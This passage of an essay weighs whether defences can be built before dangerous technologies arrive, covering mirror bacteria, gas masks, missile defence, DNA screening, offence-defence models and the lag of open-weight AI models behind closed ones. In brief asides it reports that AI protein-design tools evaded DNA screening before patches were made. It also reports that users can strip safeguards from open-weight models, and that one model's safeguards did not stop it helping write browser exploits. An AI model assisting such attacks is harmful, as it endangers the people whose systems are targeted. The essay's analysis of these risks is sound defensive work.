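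It still took a long time for anyone to look closely at the danger. Scientists first warned against mirror organisms in 1992, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that when a journalist asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us. He later signed the warning in Science. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to look for exciting projects that the American government might fund, and making mirror bacteria was one of their favourites (Ornes, 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). In the same year the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began to pay Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for biosecurity research that included mirror life,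 after one of its staff suggested looking into the risks.

Thirty-two years passed between the first warning and the first thorough analysis, while governments funded work towards creating mirror bacteria. If the bacteria had needed ten or twenty fewer years of research to build, the analysis might well have come too late. We know about this case only because some people examined the danger, and any list of dangers foreseen in time leaves out those that nobody has examined.

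Adamala and colleagues said the capability was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, give a range of 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports the same range and a cost of about half a billion dollars. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy institute, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which it says were already in use when experts raised the alarm. Szilard and Franck and colleagues had in fact raised it earlier, but the public heard nothing until the bombs had fallen.

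Mirror bacteria fit the argument's first two premises about as well as any case could. The third is different, because nobody seems to know of a defence that could contain them once they had spread. Adamala and colleagues considered resistant crops, mirror versions of antibiotics, and mirror viruses that would attack the bacteria. They thought these were very unlikely to be enough, mainly because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. For the timing condition, the development time might be reasonable, but the fielding time has no obvious end.

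Cooper and Sweere are slightly more hopeful about patients. Some existing antibiotics should still work, because they do not depend on handedness, and vaccine makers might be able to teach the immune system to recognise mirror bacteria. But antibiotics usually need help from the immune system to clear an infection, and most patients would get little of that help. Cooper and Sweere call the prospect of controlling mirror bacteria in the wider environment "close to hopeless". They don't think secure laboratories solve the problem either. One study they cite counted roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident.

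RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) concludes that prevention is "the only reliable defense". Prevention is a countermeasure, as a treaty is, but it is not the kind of defence most optimists have in mind. Nobody is using the ten years to develop a defence that would let the technology go ahead. Prevention works only if everyone able to make mirror bacteria chooses not to or is stopped. That has to remain true indefinitely, whereas a vaccine has to be invented only once. Prevention may also get harder. In a passage that Ireland quotes, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people might attempt it.

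The response has been faster than the response to asbestos. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror organisms, and Ireland reports that no research group is now known to be trying. A British government roundtable discussed the subject in January 2025, the month after the warning. Its note, *Mirror life*, distinguishes mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines, from anything that can reproduce. The UN board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The Carnegie Endowment has described an international working group that is drafting policies to prevent it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, found it reassuring that this debate began well before any dangerous experiment. The debate about bird flu started only after researchers had made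 strains that could spread between mammals.

Some scientists dispute the warning, or the restrictions that might follow from it. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, has made the fullest case against them. Zhu (2025) wrote in Nature that a mirror organism is well beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, while a cell contains hundreds to thousands of different components, many still uncharacterised. He compared early limits on basic research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early".

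Zhu would wait to make rules until scientists have assembled the first self-replicating cell from ordinary biological parts. He argues that a mirror cell would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to act. Whether this is safe depends on how long it takes to get from the ordinary cell to the mirror one. Adamala and colleagues expect that methods developed for ordinary cells could carry over to mirror cells, which would shorten that time. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala, who used to work towards mirror cells, said that she could list the remaining steps and that none relied on a breakthrough that might never happen. So she and Zhu agree that a lot of work remains, and disagree mainly about how predictable it is. Zhu declares competing interests, and Sweere, on the other side, works for the Mirror Biology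 Dialogues Fund, which campaigns on the danger.

Other doubts concern the harm itself. Zhu notes that the sugars on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in their handedness than proteins are, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than single mirror molecules do. Imperiale and Casadevall also think the immune system would keep some defences, though they would not want to rely on them. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a 2026 modelling study's argument that mirror organisms would go hungry in the wild because most food has the wrong handedness. Cooper and Sweere expect the shortage to slow the organisms but not starve them, since some common nutrients have no handedness.

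These objections make the worst outcome less likely, but its probability is still not negligible. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how one doubter changed his mind. He first put the risk at effectively zero, but after reading the report he put it at around 10 per cent, which he thought far too high to justify the limited benefits. Zhu himself is one of more than a dozen researchers who have committed to preventing the creation of dangerous organisms of either handedness. The current disagreement is mostly about how much of the research on mirror molecules governments should restrict, and how soon.

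### Who else reads the warning?

A published warning also reaches people who would like to cause the harm. The article in *Science* came with a 299-page technical report, meant to let other experts check its reasoning. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes Church as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from the published research. That person would still need years of work and probably hundreds of millions of dollars, so publication was a fairly safe choice. It would have been much riskier if the danger had required only ordinary laboratory equipment, as X-rays did, because readers might then have been able to act on the warning long before anyone could build a defence.

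In February 1939, Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep any results on neutrons from fission private. Joliot-Curie's team published its results in Nature that March and April. By the end of April, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth had written to the German War Office that nuclear physics might make an explosive many times more powerful than any in use possible.

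## Can a defence be ready before the threat exists?

Defences also have to be engineered, so whatever slows the development of a weapon will probably slow the defence against it. If one discovery makes both possible, attackers and defenders start from the same papers and face similar technical problems. A long lag between science and engineering then delays the weapon, but may delay the defence just as much.

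Suppose a weapon becomes possible 15 years after people recognise the danger, while a defence takes 15 years to develop and another 10 to install. The defence is 10 years late. If the engineering were twice as hard for both sides, the weapon would take 30 years and the defence 40, so it would still be 10 years late. When the development time equals the warning time, the two cancel out of the timing condition, leaving

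years late = fielding time + any delay in starting.

The length of the lag no longer matters. The lag helps only if the defenders have some advantage. The defence may be easier to develop than the weapon. If it took five years instead of 15, it would be ready just in time. The defenders may also start earlier or have more money, though tripling a budget rarely makes engineers work three times as fast.

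In 1940, Frisch and Peierls showed that an atomic bomb was feasible, but they could find no defence against it. They wrote in the same memorandum that no shelter could be expected to withstand such a bomb. The best reply they could suggest was to threaten Germany with a similar one.

### Designing ahead

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that engineers can design a machine long before anyone has the tools to build it, which he called "design-ahead". Defenders who do this can do most of the development while the weapon is still far off, and start building as soon as the tools exist.

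He thought this possible because engineering is easier to predict than science. Nobody can say what scientists will discover next year, since anyone who knew would already have made the discovery. But an engineer who knows the relevant laws can often work out what a device would do, even without exact figures. The designer of a suspension bridge does not need to know exactly how much load a cable will carry or how much would break it, only that the load will be safely below the breaking point.

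Drexler's historical example is Leonardo da Vinci, who understood levers and geometry. Ball bearings like the ones he drew came into use about three hundred years later, when people could make the parts accurately enough. His flying machines could never have worked, because nobody in his time understood aerodynamics. So design-ahead is promising where the science is settled, but otherwise it is close to guesswork. Anyone trying to design protection against CFCs in 1930 would have lacked the necessary science, as Leonardo did with his aircraft.

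Drexler was mainly worried about assemblers, the molecular machines that Joy later wrote about. A dangerous assembler might copy itself and spread faster than anyone could stop it. Drexler proposed "active shields", tiny machines that would fight dangerous assemblers much as white blood cells fight bacteria. He also used the term for any automatic defence that protects without threatening. For example, a system in space that fired only at mass launches of missiles, whichever side launched them, would not help either side start a war.

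He thought active shields could work for two main reasons. Living things have defended themselves against microbes for about a billion years, often successfully. Defenders also fight on home ground, where they can prepare positions and store supplies.

But Drexler expected a dangerous assembler to be far simpler to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The shield would also have to be built with assemblers, so nobody could build it until dangerous assemblers were already possible. He concluded that even vigorous preparation would probably not prevent a period of danger.

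A made-up case shows how much design-ahead could achieve. Suppose the tool that both sides need arrives in year 15, and attackers can use it for harm at once. The shield takes 12 years to design, three to build and test, and ten to install. Defenders who begin only when the tool arrives finish in year 40, 25 years late. If they have done the design beforehand, they finish in year 28, 13 years late. Drexler expected assemblers to make things very quickly, so installation might take one year instead of ten. The shield would then be complete in year 19, still four years late, and earlier design could not shorten that delay.

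Drexler planned to keep the tool away from other people during this period. He assumed that some government or alliance would have assemblers first, and hoped it would be a group of democracies. They could confine dangerous work to sealed laboratories, give the public only assemblers that could not make weapons, and destroy the records of how they made the first ones. He admitted that such measures could only delay others. His shields therefore depend on the right people being several years ahead, which engineers cannot guarantee.

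Attackers can also design ahead, and Drexler expected them to. He warned that years of quiet design work might suddenly turn into hardware once assemblers existed, and that the results could include programmable germs. If both sides prepare, the defenders save more time because their systems are harder to design, but only the attackers are ready on the day assemblers arrive.

An untested design may also fail. Safety margins work well for bridges in the wind, but an intelligent attacker will look for a shield's weakest point. Drexler proposed letting engineers and hobbyists test threats and shields against each other in sealed laboratories until they knew what a reliable shield required. He also recommended using several independent designs together, since copies of one design share its mistakes. These precautions are sensible, but realistic tests would need working assemblers, so most testing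 would happen after the danger had begun. Nobody has yet built an assembler, so his plan remains untried.

### Defences that work against many threats

Drexler wanted a shield that would stop every assembler anyone could design. People can already install more modest general-purpose defences. An air filter, for instance, catches particles whether they carry measles, influenza or an engineered virus. But a vaccine usually protects only against one microbe and its close relatives, so nobody can finish it until the microbe is known, however quickly factories can make it.

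| Defence | What it works against | What people can do before they know the threat | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | One microbe and its close relatives | Prepare methods and factories | Unrelated microbes |
| Clean indoor air | Most germs that spread through the air | Install all of it | Infection outdoors, at very close range or by other routes |
| Stockpiled respirators | Most germs that spread through the air | Buy and store them | People must wear them, and they must fit |
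| Screening of DNA orders | Known dangerous sequences and many variants of them | Build and run the system | Unfamiliar dangers, and suppliers who do not screen |

In the late 1930s William Wells, an American engineer, and his colleagues began fitting ultraviolet lamps high in the classrooms of some schools near Philadelphia to kill germs in the air. When measles spread there in 1941, it infected a much smaller share of the susceptible children in rooms with lamps than in rooms without. Later trials elsewhere found little benefit, probably because the children also infected one another on school buses and at home. So even a defence that works against nearly every airborne germ protects people only where somebody has installed it.

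People can wear respirators wherever they go. A reusable one costs a few tens of dollars and keeps for years. At 30 dollars each, a government could equip ten million essential workers for 300 million dollars, without knowing anything about the next disease except that it spreads through the air.

Screening works earlier, by making it harder for an attacker to get materials. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could defeat this software. Working only on a computer, the researchers used freely available design programs to produce altered versions of harmful proteins, and found that the screening tools could not reliably detect them. They then developed patches, which were in use before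 *Science* published the study in October 2025. Four commercial DNA suppliers took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on the website of Eric Horvitz, one of the researchers.

The engineering news site GlobalSpec reported that the patched tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have worked.

This was much like the contest between attackers and defenders that Drexler proposed, and it went well. The researchers found the weakness before any attacker is known to have used it. The fix was also quick to deploy because suppliers already had the software and only needed to update it, though it doesn't help if a supplier never applies the patch.

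Screening is still less general than an air filter. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that the software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which new proteins might be dangerous remains a significant challenge. The patched software might well miss a newly invented harmful protein unlike any on the list.

### Gas masks and missile shields

Gas warfare shows that a defence can be much easier to develop than the weapon. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released roughly 150 tonnes of chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it over the Allied lines. During a second attack two days later, Canadian soldiers held wet cloths over their faces. In May the British Army began issuing pads soaked in sodium thiosulphate, which neutralises chlorine, and by early July it had enough treated hoods for all its soldiers on the Western Front.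 The chemists had very little to invent, because textile makers had long used the same chemical to remove chlorine from bleached cloth.

Some of the improvised protection was useless. After an appeal in the Daily Mail, British volunteers quickly made tens of thousands of cotton pads, which did nothing when dry and nearly suffocated the wearer when wet. But when the British later learned that the Germans were preparing to use phosgene, a deadlier gas, they issued hoods treated against it shortly before the first phosgene attack on their lines that December. Masks were not enough, however, against mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in July 1917, because it also burns the skin.

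The Allies could have had masks before the first attack. The Scottish chemist John Stenhouse had made a respirator with a charcoal filter in 1854. In 1899 several governments, including Germany's, had agreed at The Hague not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas, so the danger was known. About a week before the attack at Ypres, a German deserter told the French about the cylinders and showed them his own protective pad, but French commanders did not believe him. The first three premises of the argument from the lag held, but the soldiers still had no masks because nobody had done the work of preparing them.

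Defence against nuclear missiles has been far harder. More than 80 years after the first nuclear test, no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. In 1975, the United States completed a missile defence system in North Dakota called Safeguard. The House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational, partly because the Soviet Union had enough warheads to overwhelm it.

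The current American system has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. In 2025 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that reliable defence against even such a small attack was still very difficult. It expected many of the hardest problems to remain unsolved for at least 15 years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, but nobody has shown that it could stop a large attack.

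Some of the difficulty is physical, because space has no air to slow down light objects. A decoy balloon can travel alongside a warhead at the same speed, and the defender has to tell them apart within minutes. Even a system that stopped 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads would let 50 through. Nobody can rehearse a real nuclear attack the way an army can test its masks with real gas.

### Why more time may not be enough

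Even defenders with plenty of time may fail. Sotos, a physician, gave several reasons for this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), which estimated how long a civilisation could survive once many people had the means to end it. He expected readers to object that somebody would eventually invent a defence.

One of Sotos's reasons is that attackers may have more than one weapon. If a million different biological attacks were possible, and each took a year to counter, people could remain in danger for a million years even if they countered every one. An influenza virus alone has about 12 trillion variants that differ from it at three places in its genome, though Sotos admits that only a tiny share of these would behave differently enough to matter. His argument is much stronger against defences that people must design separately for each attack than against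 general-purpose defences such as air filters, which work on all the variants at once.

He also distinguishes developing a defence from fielding it. Unless people can be vaccinated widely beforehand, defenders have to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the infection takes hold. Leaders must also decide in time to use what they have. The French commanders at Ypres made the wrong decision without any interference, and an attacker may try to disrupt such decisions.

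Some defences may be impossible in principle. Sotos mentions an attempt to apply a theorem by the computer scientist Fred Cohen to biology. Cohen proved that no program can detect every possible computer virus. Suppose a perfect detector could correctly report whether any given program spreads. A programmer could then write a program that ran the detector on itself and spread only if the detector reported that it was harmless. The detector would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

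The theorem does not rule out every defence. A cautious detector can block everything it does not recognise, though it will raise some false alarms, and an air filter doesn't need to identify anything. Sotos does not insist that the theorem applies to biology. His example is an attack that exploits the ability of all known living things to adjust the activity of their genes to their surroundings. If the only defence were to remove this ability, there would probably be no acceptable defence. He calls all his reasons speculative, and nobody has shown that such an attack is possible.

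Sotos's model also gives a way to estimate the cost of being late. Let E be the number of people or groups who could end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y).

With E at 10,000 and P at one in ten million, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. If a defence came ten years late, there would be roughly a 1 per cent chance that civilisation ended before it was ready. If a million people had the means, the chance over those ten years would be about 63 per cent.

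Nobody knows the right values for Sotos's model. About 180,000 people published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, but Sotos says that far fewer were engineering organisms. The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds, which makes its results too pessimistic. It is mainly useful for showing that a delay that is tolerable when two governments have a weapon may be disastrous when thousands of people have it.

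### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, the philosopher who imagined easily made nuclear weapons, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

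Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological progress will at some point produce capabilities that, in a passage Nielsen quotes, "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve problems between states, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. The hypothesis therefore implies that some technologies may have no adequate defence unless people govern the world very differently.

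Nielsen adds a calculation that makes easily made bombs seem less fanciful. If people could convert electricity efficiently into a nuclear explosion, the energy for a one-kilotonne explosion, equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT, would cost only about 50,000 dollars. The first bombs were so expensive because the energy was difficult to release, and physicists could not have known how difficult it would be before they studied the problem.

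Optimists could reply that humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far. This is some evidence, but if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to report it, and future inventions may not resemble past ones. Nielsen describes a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis, the "friendly world hypothesis", according to which catastrophic capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if people do not change how they govern the world. He regards the question as open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that Bostrom's hypothesis is false.

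A better reply starts from Nielsen's observation that the danger of a technology depends partly on the state of the world. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. An engineered virus that could devastate a world of poorly ventilated buildings might do much less harm in one with clean indoor air. People who install general-purpose defences may therefore be removing black balls from the urn without knowing it.

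This reply works much better for airborne diseases than for nuclear weapons, against which the only real protection so far has been political. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a technology without a physical defence does not have to end in catastrophe. But Sotos estimates that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. Treaties and threats of retaliation would be much less effective against thousands of individuals, some of whom did not mind dying. Bostrom suggests that a world in that position might need far more intrusive policing. Drexler had considered totalitarian policing and thought it "roughly as dangerous as the disease".

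### Who pays for protection in advance?

The defences that could be ready in time are mostly cheap and familiar, but few people want to pay for them. An inventor can sell a new weapon to a government that wants an advantage now, but protection against a weapon that doesn't exist is harder to sell. Customers may never use it, and if it works, they may conclude that they never needed it.

Nielsen notes that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. A restaurant that cleans its air also protects its customers' families and colleagues, but it can't charge them. A DNA supplier that screens carefully bears the cost and the delays, and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. According to IDT, itself a DNA supplier, Wittmann and colleagues called on governments to reward good screening and fund research into better methods.

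Governments also have weak incentives to prepare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with disaster spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet it estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

Drexler thought that sloth was perhaps the greatest danger, ahead of wickedness and incompetence. The history of the American respirator stockpile supports this view. The government released about 85 million disposable respirators from it during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace most of them. When Covid-19 reached the United States early in 2020, the stockpile held roughly 13 million, while health officials estimated that the country might need as many as 3.5 billion in a year.

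## Who gets a new capability first, attackers or defenders?

Even a government that has let its respirators run out can usually afford new technology years before a terrorist group can, and it can use that time to prepare defences. This head start has been large for nuclear weapons, but in AI it now seems to be only months. It is also much less useful when the attacker is another government.

### Why large organisations usually come first

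Clancy sets out the case for defenders having a head start in an appendix to his study of the returns to science. New technologies tend to be expensive and unreliable until engineers have worked on them for some time, so at first only governments and large companies can use them. Most people don't want to hurt strangers, so groups that do tend to be small, and small groups have to wait for prices to fall.

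His main example is the atomic bomb. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.2% of American GDP. The same share today would be roughly $60 billion a year. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but no non-state group has built one. The bomb is an unusually favourable case for defenders because the necessary material is scarce and governments guard it closely.

Biological weapons cost less, but even rich groups have found them difficult to make. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried in the early 1990s, and as far as anyone knows its biological attacks injured nobody. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been doing the research rather than getting the materials.

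Skilled researchers could overcome that obstacle, but a group planning a massacre would find them hard to recruit. A company developing a vaccine can advertise for staff and ask outside experts to look for mistakes, while a terrorist group that did either would soon attract the police. But Clancy expects AI to make expert help easier to get, which would weaken this part of the argument.

### Clancy's model

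Clancy turns the argument into a simple model. Suppose people have A₀ technological capabilities in year 0, and scientists add to them at a rate of g a year. Large organisations can use each capability at once, but small groups have to wait T years. In year t, then,

large organisations have A = A₀(1 + g)^t capabilities, and

small groups have a = A₀(1 + g)^(t − T).

Let s be the share of capabilities that protect people and o the share that are useful for attack. If large organisations only defend and small groups do all the attacking, there are sA defensive capabilities against oa offensive ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

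defensive ÷ offensive = (s/o)(1 + g)^T.

With growth of 3 per cent a year and a delay of 20 years, the ratio is 1.81 times s/o. The defenders therefore have 81 per cent more capabilities for each offensive one than they would if everybody got everything at the same time. (The 20 years here is only an illustrative figure for the time small groups take to catch up, which is a different thing from the average lag between science and technology.)

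In this model, faster science surprisingly helps the defenders. Small groups are always T years behind, and the faster capabilities grow, the more of them appear in T years. If growth doubled to 6 per cent and the delay stayed at 20 years, the factor would rise from 1.81 to 3.21. Faster growth helps the defenders even if science produces far more offensive capabilities than protective ones, though they may still have fewer capabilities than the attackers. If science produces three offensive capabilities for every protective one, a factor of 1.81 leaves the defenders with only 0.6 protective capabilities for each offensive one.

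Clancy also considers what happens if AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The attackers can then use o[a + x(A − a)], and the ratio becomes

s ÷ o[(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x].

| Growth a year (g) | Delay for small groups (T) | Share AI gives them early (x) | Defensive ÷ offensive, as a multiple of s/o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 years | 0 | 1.81 |
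| 3% | 20 years | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 3% | 20 years | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6% | 20 years | 0 | 3.21 |
| 6% | 10 years | 0 | 1.79 |
| 6% | 8 years | 0 | 1.59 |

When AI gives small groups half of what they lack, defenders lose almost two-thirds of their advantage. When it gives those groups everything they lack, the advantage disappears, and faster science no longer helps.

The last two rows show that the conclusion about faster science depends on Clancy's assumption that the delay stays fixed when growth changes. But much of what speeds up science, such as cheaper instruments and computing, also helps small groups to catch up. If growth doubles and the delay halves, the ratio barely changes. If the delay falls to eight years, defenders are worse off than with slow science. There is some reason to expect shorter delays, since Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies reach other countries sooner than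 they used to.

### When the head start doesn't help

Large organisations also attack people. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. A state of that size gets new capabilities about as early as the states defending against it, so the factor falls to 1 no matter how long terrorists have to wait. Clancy's model therefore supports optimism about attacks by small groups but not about wars between great powers.

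Counting capabilities can also be misleading, because an attacker may need only one that cannot be defended against, and the danger can grow while the ratio stays the same. Suppose large organisations have 1,000 capabilities, half protective and half offensive. With growth of 3 per cent a year and a delay of 20 years, small groups can use about 277 of the offensive ones. Ten years later they can use about 372, although the ratio is still 1.81. If each capability independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being impossible to defend against, the chance that small groups have at least one such capability rises from 24 to 31 per cent over those ten years.

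A government may also have a capability and fail to use it. In 2019 a panel of experts rated countries on how well they could prevent and handle epidemics. Clancy describes a study by Robert Omberg and Alex Tabarrok, who compared these ratings with how countries fared when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. Almost none of the ratings were related to the outcomes. Countries whose governments were generally good at carrying out policies did vaccinate sooner, but Clancy calls the results on government competence and excess deaths not particularly robust. The study suggests that experts are poor at predicting which governments will use a head start.

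### What happens when both sides invest more

Clancy's ratio leaves out how well each defence works against each attack. Military scholars have long debated this as the offence-defence balance, which is how hard and costly it is to attack compared with protecting against attack. Analysts often express the balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend three million dollars to overcome one million dollars' worth of defences, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour.

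Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that this ratio can change simply because both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an army can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. Before the Second World War, France fortified its border with Germany but did not extend the main line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army came through Belgium.

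They found the same pattern in a model of software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. The third column of this table adds a complication that the model leaves out, which is that some computers never get the repair.

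| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if every computer gets each repair | Average usable flaws per computer if four-fifths get each repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

When attackers and defenders have searched only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attackers. Once each side has found half of the flaws, more searching helps the defenders, because fewer flaws remain that only the attackers could know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought that better tools for finding flaws, including AI, might favour attackers for a while and defenders later. The change would come sooner if these tools tended to find the same flaws for everyone. But programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear.

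As the third column shows, the defenders' eventual success depends on people installing the repairs. In March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation published a repair for a serious flaw in Struts, a program used to build websites. The American credit agency Equifax did not install it everywhere. In May attackers used the flaw to enter Equifax's systems and took personal data on about 147 million people.

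Higher spending on both sides should eventually favour the defence if defenders can cover every route of attack and covering a route makes it nearly safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can defend itself this well against missiles. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, chance of getting through. If both sides spend ten times as much, so that the ship faces 100 missiles with 200 interceptors instead of ten missiles with 20, the number of hits it takes rises from about one to about nine. The crew can't build a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would start to hit one another.

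Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about defence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they reject the strategy of investing heavily in defensive technology because biological weapons and some other emerging technologies look much easier to use than to defend against. This is part of their case for halting the development of advanced AI, which their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to do.

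Whether Barnett and Scher are right about biology probably depends on the type of defence, as with Sotos's argument. Separate vaccines could never cover every route, but a country has a finite number of buildings, and cleaning the air in all of them would cover most of the places where an airborne germ spreads. The early spending would achieve little, as with the half-built wall and the later school trials of ultraviolet lamps, in which children probably also caught measles on the bus. Barnett and Scher's pessimism is therefore reasonable about the defences most countries have now, but less convincing about what defenders could ever do.

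Power stations, waterworks and hospitals are a hard case for a different reason. Much of their equipment runs on old software, which the operators often can't fix without switching off something people depend on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of releasing dangerous AI models, who says that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In the software model, such places may stay near the bottom of the third column for many years, with every flaw found but a fifth of the machines still open to attack.

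Some optimists appeal to history instead of models. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, partly because the long-run rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear trend despite enormous changes in weapons. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. This objection seems right. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, although nobody can defend a city against them. The death rate depends heavily on how often people choose to attack, which can stay low for decades while the means of attack become much more powerful.

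### The head start in AI

We can measure how far behind small groups are more directly in AI than in most fields, because some companies publish their models for anyone to download. These open-weight models are named after the numbers ("weights") that a model learns in training. The strongest models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer, who can watch for misuse and ban users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The lag between the best closed model and an equally good open one is therefore a rough guide to how long anyone can control a dangerous ability.

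Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

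GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so closed models' lead appeared to be shrinking. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests are a poor guide to whether an attack on a well-protected company would succeed. But a determined attacker would try harder to get the best out of the open models than AISI, which made no special effort to do so.

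Other evidence suggests a somewhat longer lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the gap may be almost twice as large as public tests suggest. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on writing attacks for known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping.

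All these estimates are far below the 20-year delay that gave the factor of 1.81. In Clancy's formula, a four-month lead with growth of 3 per cent a year gives defenders an advantage of only about 1 per cent. Capabilities would have to grow nearly sixfold every year for a four-month lead to match the 20-year delay. Most of the things that protect a hospital or a power station are not improving very quickly, though AI abilities may be. Small groups are likely to be further behind in biology than in computing, because an open model can write code but can't supply a laboratory, so the comparison is a little unfair to the optimist.

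### Giving defenders the strongest models first

In 2026 the top American developers began to use the lead deliberately. In April, Anthropic gave its new Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI also reserved its strongest cyber tools for approved users. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its tests began. It warned that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict when open models would match them.

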